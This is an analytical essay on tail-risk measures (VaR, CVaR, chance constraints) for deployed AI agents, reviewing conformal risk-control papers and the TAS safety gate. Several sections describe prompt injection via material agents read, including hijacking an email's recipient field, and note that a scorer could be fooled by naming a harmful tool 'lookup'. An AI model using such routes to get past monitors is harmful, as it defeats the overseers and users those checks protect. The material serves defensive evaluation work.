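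Part of the answer is that $5 million understates the cost, because closure also destroys the company's future profits. If the business is worth $20 million to its owners, a 0.1% chance of losing it costs them $20,000 a month, twice what the agent saves. The company can pay only $1 million of the damage, so its creditors and customers bear the other $4 million. A full accounting would include their losses, but the owners have little reason to count them.

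Expected values also don't depend on a gamble being repeated. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of confidence and intend it for one-time events as well as events with a known frequency. A company can therefore apply a utility function to a single gamble and set the utility of closing down as low as its owners think it should be.

This answers the objection in principle, but the owners still have to decide how bad closure would be. They can't treat it as infinitely bad, because every business decision carries some chance of closure, and even the smallest chance would then outweigh any benefit. With a finite value, they may end up accepting more danger than they expected. If they put the total cost of closure at $8 million, its expected cost is $8,000 a month, and the agent looks worth running despite an 11% chance of closure within ten years. Owners who found 11% too high could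 keep raising the value until the agent no longer looked worth running, but it would be simpler to limit the chance of closure directly.

### When the average never settles

A cost-weighted target also requires estimating the average loss, which is very hard to do well for some distributions. The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses dominated by a few huge events. If the smallest possible loss is m, the chance of a loss above x is (m/x)^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is α × m/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

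Suppose incidents cost at least $1,000 and α is 1.1. Half of them cost less than about $1,900, but the mean is $11,000 because the worst 1% account for about two-thirds of the total cost. A company that averaged its first 100 incidents would probably get less than half the true mean, so it would check too little if it followed the review rule. If α were below 1, the average would tend to keep rising as more incidents came in.

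No company can lose an infinite amount, so the mean is finite in practice, but it can depend heavily on the largest possible loss. With α at 0.8, the mean is about $16,000 if losses are capped at $1 million and about $75,000 if they are capped at $1 billion, even though only about one incident in 250 would exceed $1 million. Switching to CVaR doesn't solve this, because CVaR is an average of the worst outcomes and is even more sensitive to the cap.

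It remains unclear how heavy the tail is for AI agents. Pan and colleagues point out that incident records rarely show how much work the systems had done, so nobody can turn incident counts into rates. Until better records exist, a company can make its average easier to estimate by lowering the ceiling on the harm one error can do, for example by giving an agent credentials that reach only one customer's records at a time. It would have to do this before it knew the average, so if the tail is very heavy, cost weighting depends on a separate limit on the worst outcome.

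## The case for limiting the worst outcomes

A company that limits its worst outcomes caps the risk of severe losses, and keeps to that cap even when a riskier option would cost less on average. For example, it might require that its agents have no more than a 1% chance of causing over $1 million of damage in any month. People who favor such limits can accept the cost that cost weighting assigns to every error. They object that two agents with the same average loss can differ greatly in how much they lose in a bad month, and that the company has to be able to survive that loss.

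Robot designers face the same choice. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. But they point out that a car built never to crash "would never leave the garage". A limit on severe outcomes is a compromise between designing for the average and designing for the worst case.

### Four ways to write the limit

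Let L be the loss over some period, so that a higher L is worse, and let β be the share of outcomes that counts as the tail, such as 5%. (Some textbooks write 95% where these formulas have 5%.)

A chance constraint names a loss, ℓ, and limits the probability of exceeding it:

P(L > ℓ) ≤ β

A limit on severe outcomes can also apply to an event, such as the deletion of a production database, instead of an amount. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision.

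Value at risk (VaR) starts from the probability and gives the loss:

VaR_β(L) = the smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ β

If the 1% VaR is $40,000 a month, the loss exceeds $40,000 in at most one month in 100. Requiring this VaR to be at most ℓ is the same as imposing the chance constraint above.

Neither limit depends on how far a loss goes past the threshold. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a robot can use either of two controllers. The first produces a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second produces a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. The 30% VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimized VaR would choose the second, despite its 20% chance of a loss of 10 billion.

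Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst β of outcomes. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimize it while calculating VaR along the way. Their method writes CVaR as

CVaR_β(L) = min over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / β }

Here z is a trial threshold, max(L − z, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't, and E is the average over all outcomes. Suppose a company sets aside z dollars in advance and pays a penalty of 1/β dollars for each dollar of average overrun. Setting aside more reduces the penalties but ties up more money. The lowest possible total cost is the CVaR, and VaR is always one of the values of z that achieves it.

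A spectral risk measure lets the company choose how much weight each part of the distribution gets. In the notation used here, the definition that Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, gives is

M_φ(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) × VaR_p(L) dp

The function φ(p) is the weight on the loss exceeded with probability p, so a small p means a very bad outcome. The weights can't be negative, they must integrate to one, and they can't increase as p increases. In Acerbi's words, the measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. CVaR puts a weight of 1/β on the worst fraction β of outcomes and zero on the rest. VaR doesn't meet these conditions, because it puts all the weight on a single loss and none on worse ones.

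CFA Institute's *Are Spectral Risk Measures Respectable Enough* (2014) objects that CVaR gives every loss in the tail the same weight, so anyone who uses it is risk neutral about the size of those losses. A company that cares more about the largest losses could choose weights that keep rising towards the worst outcome. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use such weighted averages to limit harmful outputs from language models.

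### Two schemes with the same average

Suppose a company can run its agents under one of two schemes. Scheme X causes $1,000 of small billing errors every month. Scheme Y has a 1% chance each month of an error that costs $100,000 and otherwise costs nothing.

| Scheme | Mean | 1% VaR | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Y | $1,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

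Overseers who minimize expected loss would be indifferent between the schemes, but a cap of $10,000 on either CVaR would rule out Y. The 1% VaR makes Y look safer than X because Y's losses exceed $0 in exactly 1% of months. If the company measured VaR at 0.9% instead, Y's figure would jump from $0 to $100,000, whereas CVaR has no jumps of this kind. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, regard VaR's jumps as a serious defect in a number that enormous sums may depend on.

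The $20,000 figure is the average loss over Y's worst 5% of months. Only 1% of months are bad, so the other 4% are months with no loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev say that CVaR "splits the atom" because it includes only enough of the zero-loss months to fill the worst 5%. Two simpler calculations give the wrong answer. Averaging only the losses above the 5% VaR, which is $0, gives $100,000, and averaging all losses of at least $0 includes every month and gives $1,000. These shortcuts can also be wrong by a large factor for AI agents, because most of their actions cause no loss.

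### Coherence and splitting a risk

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone explain the properties with an imaginary agency that makes owners deposit money before they can operate a robot. The risk, ρ, is the size of the deposit.

- Monotonicity: if agent A costs at least as much as agent B whatever happens, A needs at least as large a deposit.
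- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $100 raises the deposit by $100.
- Positive homogeneity: if every loss doubles, so does the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two agents together need no larger a deposit than the two would need separately, or ρ(A + B) ≤ ρ(A) + ρ(B).

Some popular measures fail these requirements. One is the mean plus the variance, which engineers often use to penalize erratic behavior. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose loss is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with equal probability, with one whose loss is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The first controller is never worse and sometimes better, but it gets the worse score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its losses are more spread out.

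VaR has every property except subadditivity, so minimizing it can lead a company to concentrate its risks. Suppose one agent looks after customer records worth $100,000 and has a 4% chance of destroying them in a year. The company could instead split the records equally between two agents, each with an independent 4% chance of destroying its half. The chance of losing everything would fall from 4% to 0.16%, though the chance of losing at least half would rise to 7.8%. The average loss is $4,000 either way. However, splitting the records raises the 5% VaR from $0 to $50,000, so a company that minimized VaR would leave them all with one agent. Splitting them lowers CVaR over the worst 5% from $80,000 to $51,600.

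Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, adds that VaR doesn't let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. If ten departments each keep their CVaR below $10,000, the company's CVaR can't exceed $100,000, however closely their failures are linked. VaR doesn't guarantee this, since each half of the customer records has a 5% VaR of $0, but the two halves together have a 5% VaR of $50,000.

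According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

### How little a rare catastrophe moves CVaR

CVaR has a limitation that is easy to overlook. If losses are never negative, setting z = 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns the expression in braces into E[L]/β. CVaR is the minimum over every z, so it can't be larger than that:

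CVaR_β(L) ≤ E[L] / β

CVaR over the worst 5% is therefore at most 20 times the mean, and over the worst 1% at most 100 times. Likewise, a spectral measure whose largest weight is 20 can't exceed 20 times the mean.

Suppose scheme X gains a one-in-a-million chance each month of a $10 million loss. The mean rises from $1,000 to $1,010, and CVaR over the worst 5% rises from $1,000 to $1,200. An extra $200 a month in routine billing errors would have raised CVaR by the same amount. A company could cap its CVaR at $1,200 and still face a possible loss of $10 million, because CVaR averages losses over the tail and does not limit the largest one.

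Many agents cause losses in fewer than 5% of tasks. For these agents, CVaR over the worst 5% is exactly 20 times the mean, so it ranks them exactly as the mean does. The file formatter that fails once in 100 tasks and the improved deleter that fails once in 500,000 both have a mean loss of 10 cents a task. Both have a CVaR of $2 over the worst 5% of tasks and $10 over the worst 1%. They differ only when the tail is smaller than 1%. Over the worst 0.1%, the formatter's CVaR is $10 and the deleter's is $100. A company that limits per-task CVaR over the worst 5% may therefore believe it has added protection against disasters when its limit is equivalent to one on mean loss.

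A smaller β makes CVaR more sensitive to rare events, but the company must then estimate a part of the distribution for which it may have few or no observations. A chance constraint is simpler for a catastrophe that the company can name in advance. For example, the company can require that the probability of a $10 million loss be below one in ten million a month. Scheme X would fail that requirement however small its average loss was.

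### Per action, per month or across every copy

The period over which losses are measured can matter as much as the choice of measure. Suppose the company runs 30,000 tasks a month with either the formatter or the improved deleter. The mean loss is $3,000 a month for both. The formatter's small errors average out, so its worst 5% of months cost about $3,400 each on average. The deleter destroys a file in about 6% of months, so its worst 5% cost about $52,000 each on average. The two agents have the same 5% CVaR per task, but the deleter's 5% CVaR per month is about 15 times the formatter's.

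A small chance of error per action can also become large over many actions. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic error on each action and takes 1,000 actions a day, the chance of at least one such error is about 0.02% in a session of 200 actions, 3% in a month and 31% in a year. Running 1,000 copies of the agent would lead to an average of about 30 such errors a month. These probabilities assume that errors occur independently.

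Copies of the same model often don't fail independently. They may all misread the same kind of instruction or receive the same faulty update. If 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance a month of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected total loss is $50,000 a month whether they fail independently or all at once. If they fail independently, the total will rarely exceed $150,000 in a month. If they all fail at once, there is a 0.1% chance each month of losing $50 million.

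| How the copies fail | Mean total | 1% VaR of total | CVaR of total, worst 1% | Chance of a $50 million month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $50,000 | $200,000 | About $220,000 | Practically zero |
| All together | $50,000 | $0 | $5 million | 0.1% |

Each copy has a CVaR of $5,000 in both cases, so a limit on each copy would have the same result in both. The VaR of the total is misleading because it falls to zero in the far more dangerous case. The CVaR of the total is over 20 times as large when the copies fail together. It then equals the sum of the copies' separate CVaRs, which is the most that subadditivity allows. This equality fits one of Majumdar and Pavone's requirements, that holding two costs that always rise and fall together should bring no benefit from diversification.

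Whether an agent meets a limit can also depend on when someone checks it. Suppose an agent gets one of two jobs each morning, with equal probability. The first job always costs $100. The second has a 1-in-400 chance of a $2,000 loss and otherwise costs nothing. Both have a CVaR of $100 over the worst 5%, so the agent meets a $100 limit every morning. On the evening before, when nobody knows which job it will be, the CVaR is $147.50 and the agent exceeds the limit. The CVaR is higher because the worst 5% of the combined outcomes contains only $2,000 losses and $100 costs, whereas the second job's own worst 5% consists mostly of outcomes that cost nothing.

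Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar inconsistency and propose working backwards one step at a time, applying the measure at each step to the cost of that step plus the risk of what follows. The evening figure in this example would then be $100. They acknowledge that a figure calculated this way is harder to interpret than a single limit on the total. For an agent that runs for weeks, a company would have to choose between a limit its managers can understand and one that always gives the same result in the evening and the morning.

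### Why accept a higher average loss?

The most familiar reason to limit the worst outcomes is aversion to ruin. If a $5 million loss would ruin the owners, a chance constraint suits them better than CVaR, because their own position would be no worse after losing $50 million than after losing $5 million.

That indifference is a problem for the customers and creditors who bear the rest of the damage and usually have no share in the savings that made the risk worthwhile. CVaR is the better measure for them because it keeps rising with the size of the loss. Limiting it makes the company count harm that it could otherwise leave to others, though it doesn't compensate anyone. A cost-weighted average that included all third-party losses would also count this harm, but it would still let a saving for one person offset a disaster for another.

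Another reason to limit the worst outcomes is that the estimated mean may be wrong. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of tail measures in planning and control, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) explain that every coherent measure equals the highest mean loss over some set of possible probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the company estimated. Scheme Y's CVaR of $20,000, for example, is what its mean loss would be if the chance of the $100,000 error were 20% instead of 1%. Capping CVaR therefore protects a company that has underestimated the chance of a disaster by a factor of up to 20. It doesn't protect against failures that nobody thought of, which were in effect given a probability of zero, or against losses that turn out larger than expected.

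A utility function can make large losses count for more, as supporters of cost weighting can point out, but expected utility still can't represent some common attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) shows this with an old example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases the choice is whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no utility function can produce both preferences. People seem to care about the whole distribution of outcomes, and in particular about giving up a guarantee. Defenders of expected utility can call this a mistake, with well-developed arguments from axioms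 of rational choice, but a developer whose agents act for ordinary users would still have to decide whether to override what those users want.

### The risk-neutral reply

The main objection to a tail limit is its cost. Suppose the company has a third scheme, Z, with a 0.5% chance each month of a $100,000 loss. Its mean monthly loss is $500, half that of scheme X, but its CVaR over the worst 1% is $50,000, so a $10,000 cap rules it out. If 1,000 departments each follow the cap and choose X for ten years, they lose $120 million. If they choose Z and their failures are independent, they will almost certainly lose between $50 million and $70 million. In that case the cap costs the company at least $50 million, even though Z posed no serious risk of disaster to the company as a whole.

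Philosophers call this a long-run argument. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, applies it to Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which can give extra weight to worse outcomes much as a spectral measure does. Thoma argues that rational agents generally judge a whole course of action rather than each choice separately. Over a long series of choices, following Buchak's theory is then approximately the same as maximizing expected utility, so a person who would refuse one favorable gamble should accept a thousand of them.

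In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson finds exceptions to the argument, including options with equal expected values, choices with especially high stakes and choices near the end of a person's life. Schemes X and Y have equal expected values, so repetition gives the company no reason to stop preferring X. Costs can also take a long time to average out. Over ten years, scheme Y has about a 30% chance of costing nothing and a 12% chance of costing at least $300,000, while scheme X would cost exactly $120,000.

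The long-run argument also depends on whose choices are added together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an artificial agent, such as a self-driving car, acts on behalf of its user or of the designer or regulator who controls many such agents. A user faces only a few of the gambles and may reasonably be risk averse, but Thoma argues that for a designer, who sees all of them, the only reasonable policy is to make each agent risk neutral, because the total will almost certainly be better.

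"Almost certainly" holds only if the failures are largely independent. If 1,000 copies fail together, the losses don't average out, and the designer faces one very large gamble. High stakes are also among Wilkinson's exceptions. A designer could accept Thoma's argument for ordinary errors, let each agent minimize expected loss on them, and apply a tail limit to the combined loss from all copies.

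That limit would do little for individual users. If 1,000 users each adopt scheme Y and their failures are independent, about ten of them will lose $100,000 each in an average month, for a combined loss of about $1 million. The combined loss rises only to about $1.9 million in the worst 1% of months, so a $2 million cap would never rule out the scheme, even though some users were ruined every month. Protecting them requires a separate limit for each user, but a per-user limit doesn't measure the risk that all the copies will fail on the same day.

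## Tail limits applied to language models and agents

A company that wants to cap severe losses has to turn the cap into a setting on its agents' controls, such as the score at which a classifier blocks an action. Statisticians first solved the easier problem of limiting the average loss, and several teams have since extended the solution to tail losses.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

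Suppose a classifier scores each action an agent proposes from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous), and the overseer blocks every action that scores above a cutoff, λ. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing λ so that the expected loss stays within a limit, α.

1. Collect n past cases in which someone has established how much harm the action would do. These are the calibration data.
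2. For each possible cutoff, work out the loss in every case. A blocked action causes no loss.
3. Add up the losses, add one more loss of B, the largest possible, and divide by n + 1.
4. Pick the least cautious cutoff at which the result is within the limit.

As a formula, the condition is

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B accounts for the next case, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Suppose the loss is 1 when a dangerous action gets through and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 1%. With 999 past cases, the cutoff can let through at most nine dangerous actions, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. With 99 cases, it can't let through any. With fewer than 99, no cutoff qualifies and the overseer must use the most cautious setting.

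The guarantee depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning every order of the cases is equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, so its expected loss is the average loss over all n + 1 cases. A new version of the agent's model or an attacker who has studied the classifier would break exchangeability.

The other main assumption is that a stricter cutoff never increases the loss in any case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the overseer chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that the assumption keeps the choice of cutoff stable when one case is added or removed, and the second shows that this stability gives the guarantee. A method that was stable for some other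 reason could therefore also work.

This assumption is doubtful for agents. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the expected loss may not fall steadily when the setting changes which actions a system takes. For example, an agent that can't delete a folder might overwrite the files in it. Someone estimating harm from logs recorded under a looser cutoff would count the blocked deletion as harm avoided and miss the overwriting, which those logs would not show.

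The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical imaging model could miss, using 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a large share of the splits must have come out above 10%. A hospital that calibrates the model once could therefore exceed the limit.

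### Limits on the average, applied to escalation

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses this method to decide when a cheap model should defer to a stronger model or a person. The cheap model scores every possible answer. If the top-scoring answer leads the others by more than a threshold, it is used. Otherwise, the stronger model or person chooses among the answers within the threshold of the top score.

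The test of the rule used 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap model and GPT-4.1 as the stronger one. The limit applied to the accuracy lost compared with sending every question to GPT-4.1.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Questions escalated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 27.7% | 62.1% |
| 15 points | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| 5 points | 78.9% | 80.6% |
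| GPT-4.1 answers everything | 100% | 83.3% |

The limit held each time, but when it was tight, the stronger model had to handle most of the questions. Using the threshold to choose which questions to escalate was only slightly better than choosing at random. At the same cost, a random router was one to three points less accurate at limits of 20 points or below, and one point more accurate at 25. The overseer mainly gains control over the error rate.

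A limit on the average can also hold while the dangerous cases all fail. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, show this within single tool calls. In a call to send an email, for example, a web page that the agent has read may reasonably influence the body field but should never set the recipient field. On InjecAgent, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, the violation rate across all fields was 2.9%, within the 10% limit. Yet every attack on a "target" field, which determines where an action goes, got through. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in the study's data, so even a 1% limit on the average would allow violations in about 8% of target fields.

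The proposed remedy is a separate limit and threshold for each kind of field. With a limit of 1%, violations occurred in 0% to 0.3% of target fields across six models, but the agents scored only 9% to 15% on the study's measure of useful work. One method with a single threshold scored 23% to 43%, but it let through violations in as many as 21% of target fields. All these figures come from a diagnostic detector that compares each field with the attacker's own text, which no deployed detector could do.

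Passwords and other credentials were too rare to have their own limit. The calibration sets contained at most 22 credential fields, and a 1% limit requires 99. Rahman and colleagues pool these fields with other high-risk fields, so an average can still hide credential failures, although it covers a smaller group of fields.

### Three extensions to the tail

CVaR doesn't fit the original method directly because it can't be calculated for each case separately and then averaged. Whether a loss counts towards CVaR depends on how large the other losses are.

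Chen and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by estimating the tail directly and adding a margin for sampling error. Their method samples several replies to each prompt and discards those that a toxicity classifier scores above a cutoff. If none remain, the model declines to answer. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the remaining replies, so a stricter cutoff can never raise the loss. Using prompts whose replies people have rated, the method estimates the CVaR of this loss at each cutoff and adds the margin. It then picks the loosest cutoff for which the total is within the limit at that cutoff and at every stricter one.

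The guarantee comes with a confidence level, such as 95%, which means that at most 5% of calibrations would choose a cutoff that leaves the true CVaR above the limit. For a company that will calibrate once, this is more useful than a guarantee about the average calibration. The main version is approximate but becomes more accurate with more prompts. Two alternatives hold at any sample size but choose stricter cutoffs. All three require new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. They don't require an accurate classifier, because a poor one just makes the model sample more replies before one passes.

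The experiment used 10,000 prompts and Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model. All three versions kept CVaR within its limit on prompts held back for testing, and the main version needed the fewest samples. An automated toxicity model supplied the "human" ratings, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the classifier. The narrowest tail was the worst 10% of prompts, which is very wide if the concern is an agent that destroys a file once in 500,000 tasks.

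Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, found a way to reuse the original method. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula defines CVaR as a minimum over trial thresholds z, so any single z gives a figure at least as high:

CVaR_β(L) ≤ E[z + max(L − z, 0) / β]

Once z is fixed, the expression in brackets is an ordinary loss that can be calculated for each case. Keeping its average below α also keeps CVaR below α. This result holds at any sample size, without a separate confidence level, as long as the losses are exchangeable, bounded and move in only one direction as the setting changes, and the overseer chooses z using other data.

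Limiting the average loss in a narrow tail requires many calibration cases. If losses range from 0 to B, the formula requires at least B/(αβ) − 1 cases. Suppose an error by an agent can cost up to $1 million, and a company wants to keep CVaR over the worst 1% of tasks below $10,000. The company needs at least 9,999 calibration tasks, even if none of them caused a loss. If an error could cost $10 million, it needs at least 99,999.

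The tail experiment used a battery that buys and sells electricity. CVaR stayed within its limit over the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes, but at 10% and 5% the best z was at or very near zero. With z at zero, the method limits the average loss, counting profits as zero, to a tenth or a twentieth of the CVaR limit, respectively. Only the 1% setting therefore tested a tail measure that was distinct from an average.

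Yeh and colleagues also retrained the price-forecasting model to account for the limit. This improved the operator's overall objective, which combines profit with battery health and flexibility, by 7% to 23% compared with adding the limit after training. But they set the ceiling on losses from past data, and a loss larger than any in those data could break the guarantee.

Both methods assume that the future resembles the calibration data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*. Their method adjusts the cutoff after every round, making it stricter after bad losses and looser after quiet periods. It even allows for an adversary who chooses each loss after seeing the cutoff. It requires bounded losses and a safe setting, such as declining to answer, that brings the loss to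 its minimum.

After T rounds, the CVaR of the losses exceeds the limit by at most C/√T, where C is a constant. This guarantee is weak for narrow tails. If losses range from 0 to 1 and the tail is the worst 5% of them, C is more than 100, so even after 10,000 rounds the bound on the excess is larger than the largest possible loss.

The method did much better than that in practice. With Llama 3.2 3B and a stream of increasingly toxic replies, CVaR over the worst 15% stayed close to its target of 0.1. A fixed cutoff, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples with the 2025 method, was far stricter than necessary and kept CVaR well below the target. The experiment therefore shows that constant adjustment can avoid needless refusals, but not that the fixed cutoff was dangerous.

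Chen and colleagues also ran the online method on a portfolio of US stocks and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. The portfolio's CVaR rose modestly in crises such as 2008 but stayed near the target on average. The method adjusts only after a loss has occurred, so it is better suited to limiting toxic replies or daily trading losses than to preventing the deletion of a company's only database. In that case, the first loss may be the one the company most wanted to prevent.

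### A shared budget for an agent's whole task

None of those experiments involved an agent that acts through tools. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a tail measure to such agents. Its system, TAS, checks each step but has no statistical guarantee.

1. The agent proposes an action, and TAS samples 200 possible outputs for that step from the agent's language model.
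2. Each output gets a cost, which combines fixed scoring rules with a rating from another model, GPT-5 mini.
3. TAS takes a weighted average of roughly the most expensive 5% of outputs, with slightly more weight on the costlier ones.
4. It compares this figure with what remains of a budget of 20 for the whole task.
5. If the figure is within the budget, the agent goes ahead and the actual cost comes off the budget. If it is too high, TAS rejects the action and asks the agent for another. After repeated failures, for example three, it returns a fixed safe response and ends the task.

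The scoring rules are based on the tool's name, what it does, whether it reaches outside the company and whether personal data are involved. Reading an internal file scores about 0.4 under these rules, while emailing an outside address scores at least 38.9, nearly twice the whole budget, before the model's rating adjusts the figure. Because all steps share the budget, an action that would pass early in a task may fail after several moderately risky steps, whereas a gate that judges each action separately ignores the earlier steps.

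The samples give a limited picture of the tail. They show only how the agent's own output might vary, and an outcome with a 1-in-10,000 chance would appear in only about 2% of checks. The method also depends on accurate ratings. When Pan and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the ratings, attack success rose by only half a point. But rating errors caused by an attacker wouldn't be random. The rules could give a harmful tool a low score every time if its name included "lookup".

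### Replacing the tail with an average

The study directly compares a tail measure with an average. On Agent Security Bench, attackers tried to make agents take harmful actions, either through the user's request (direct injection) or through material that the agents read while working (indirect injection). The figures below are averages over Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

| Version | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
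|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% | 63.6% |
| Average in place of the tail measure | 78.9% | 46.8% | 58.9% |
| No extra weight on the costliest outputs | 62.5% | 38.7% | 55.2% |
| One sampled output in place of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 62.6% |
| No budget | 85.5% | 55.0% | 62.9% |
| No defense | 76.9% | 48.6% | 61.8% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that an average misses rare, severe failures. The full system did much better than the average version, which stopped hardly any more attacks than no defense. But the comparison changed both the measure and how strict the test was. The appendix lists a single budget of 20, chosen for the full system, and mentions no separate budget for the average version. An average is lower than a tail measure of the same costs, so the same budget is easier to meet with an average.

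Suppose 189 of the 200 sampled outputs score 1 and the other 11 score 60. TAS rejects the action because the tail measure is 60, while the version that uses the average allows it because the average is about 4.2. With a budget of 4, the average-based version would have rejected it too. It would be fairer to tune each version's budget until both completed the same share of harmless tasks, then count the successful attacks.

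Results from the one-sample version support this explanation. The cost of a single random output on average equals the mean cost, so that version also had an easier test to pass, and it stopped about as few attacks as the average version.

An easier test can't explain everything, though. It should let more harmless actions through, but on three of the four models, the average version completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. Removing the weights should also have barely changed the score, since the worst output in the tail gets only about 5% more weight than the least severe one, but the success rate of direct attacks rose by 17 points. Either the version without weights differed in some other way or results vary a lot between runs, and both possibilities make the 34-point gap between the tail and the average harder to interpret.

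Even in a fair comparison, attack success would be the wrong measure for severe outcomes, because it is an average that counts a leaked meeting time the same as a stolen payment. Pan and colleagues also plot how often steps reach high costs, and TAS does much better than the other defenses they plot. But those costs come from the same scorer that TAS uses to block actions, so the plot mainly confirms that TAS blocks actions its scorer rates as high-cost.

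The remaining failure rates are high as well. TAS reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 77% to 45%, compared with 64% for the best rival defense in that test. But a company that wants less than a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe couldn't rely on a defense that fails against nearly half of direct attacks. It would also need to know how often attackers try and how much damage they do when they succeed, and the benchmark measures neither.

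### The cost in useful work

On Agent Security Bench, the protection doesn't seem to have reduced task completion. Without an attack, agents with TAS finished 63.6% of tasks and undefended agents finished 61.8%. Results for GPT-4o were better still on AgentDojo, another test of injected instructions, where the rate of successful attacks fell from 47.5% to 3.9% and the score for useful work rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. For GPT-5.2, the attack rate fell from 6.8% to 1.4% and the score for useful work fell by half a point.

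The scoring model's prompt has an optional field for the attacker's goal, which a real overseer wouldn't know. If the experiments used that field, these results are too optimistic.

It is also hard to tell how many harmless actions TAS blocks. Pan and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 36.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but this is 100% minus the useful-work score. By the same calculation, the undefended agent, which blocks nothing, has a rate of 43.3%. The figure therefore mixes false alarms with tasks that the agent failed on its own.

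When Pan and colleagues varied the budget from 5 to 10,000, on all four models larger budgets let agents complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed. Averaging over a wider tail had the same effect. They chose a budget of 20 and a 5% tail after looking at direct attacks on the same benchmark, so the headline results may somewhat overstate the method's performance. The sampling and scoring also bring computation to 2.3 times that of an undefended agent.

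## The case for fixed rules on classes of dangerous action

Supporters of fixed rules argue that such rules require only a judgment about which kinds of action could do severe harm. Pass rates, expected losses and tail limits all depend on an estimate of how often things go wrong, which for rare disasters may be little better than a guess. A company that can't estimate how often its agent will wipe a database can still give the agent credentials that can't delete anything. The overseer can block dangerous actions, escalate them, or redesign the system so that they can't do much damage.

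Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have for decades sorted hazards by consequence and set a separate requirement for each class, much as factories do for critical defects. They also reject some designs no matter how reliable the parts appear.

### Hazard classes and the single-failure rule

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets out one accepted way to show that an airliner's systems meet the agency's rules. The manufacturer works out how each function of the aircraft could fail and puts each "failure condition" in one of five classes.

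| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
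| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Because each class has its own limit, a manufacturer can't offset a higher chance of a crash with fewer minor faults. It also can't lower a risk figure by averaging in the safer parts of a flight, so a failure that matters only during landing has to meet the limit during landing. An overseer who applied this to an agent would judge its deletions separately from the thousands of harmless file reads around them.

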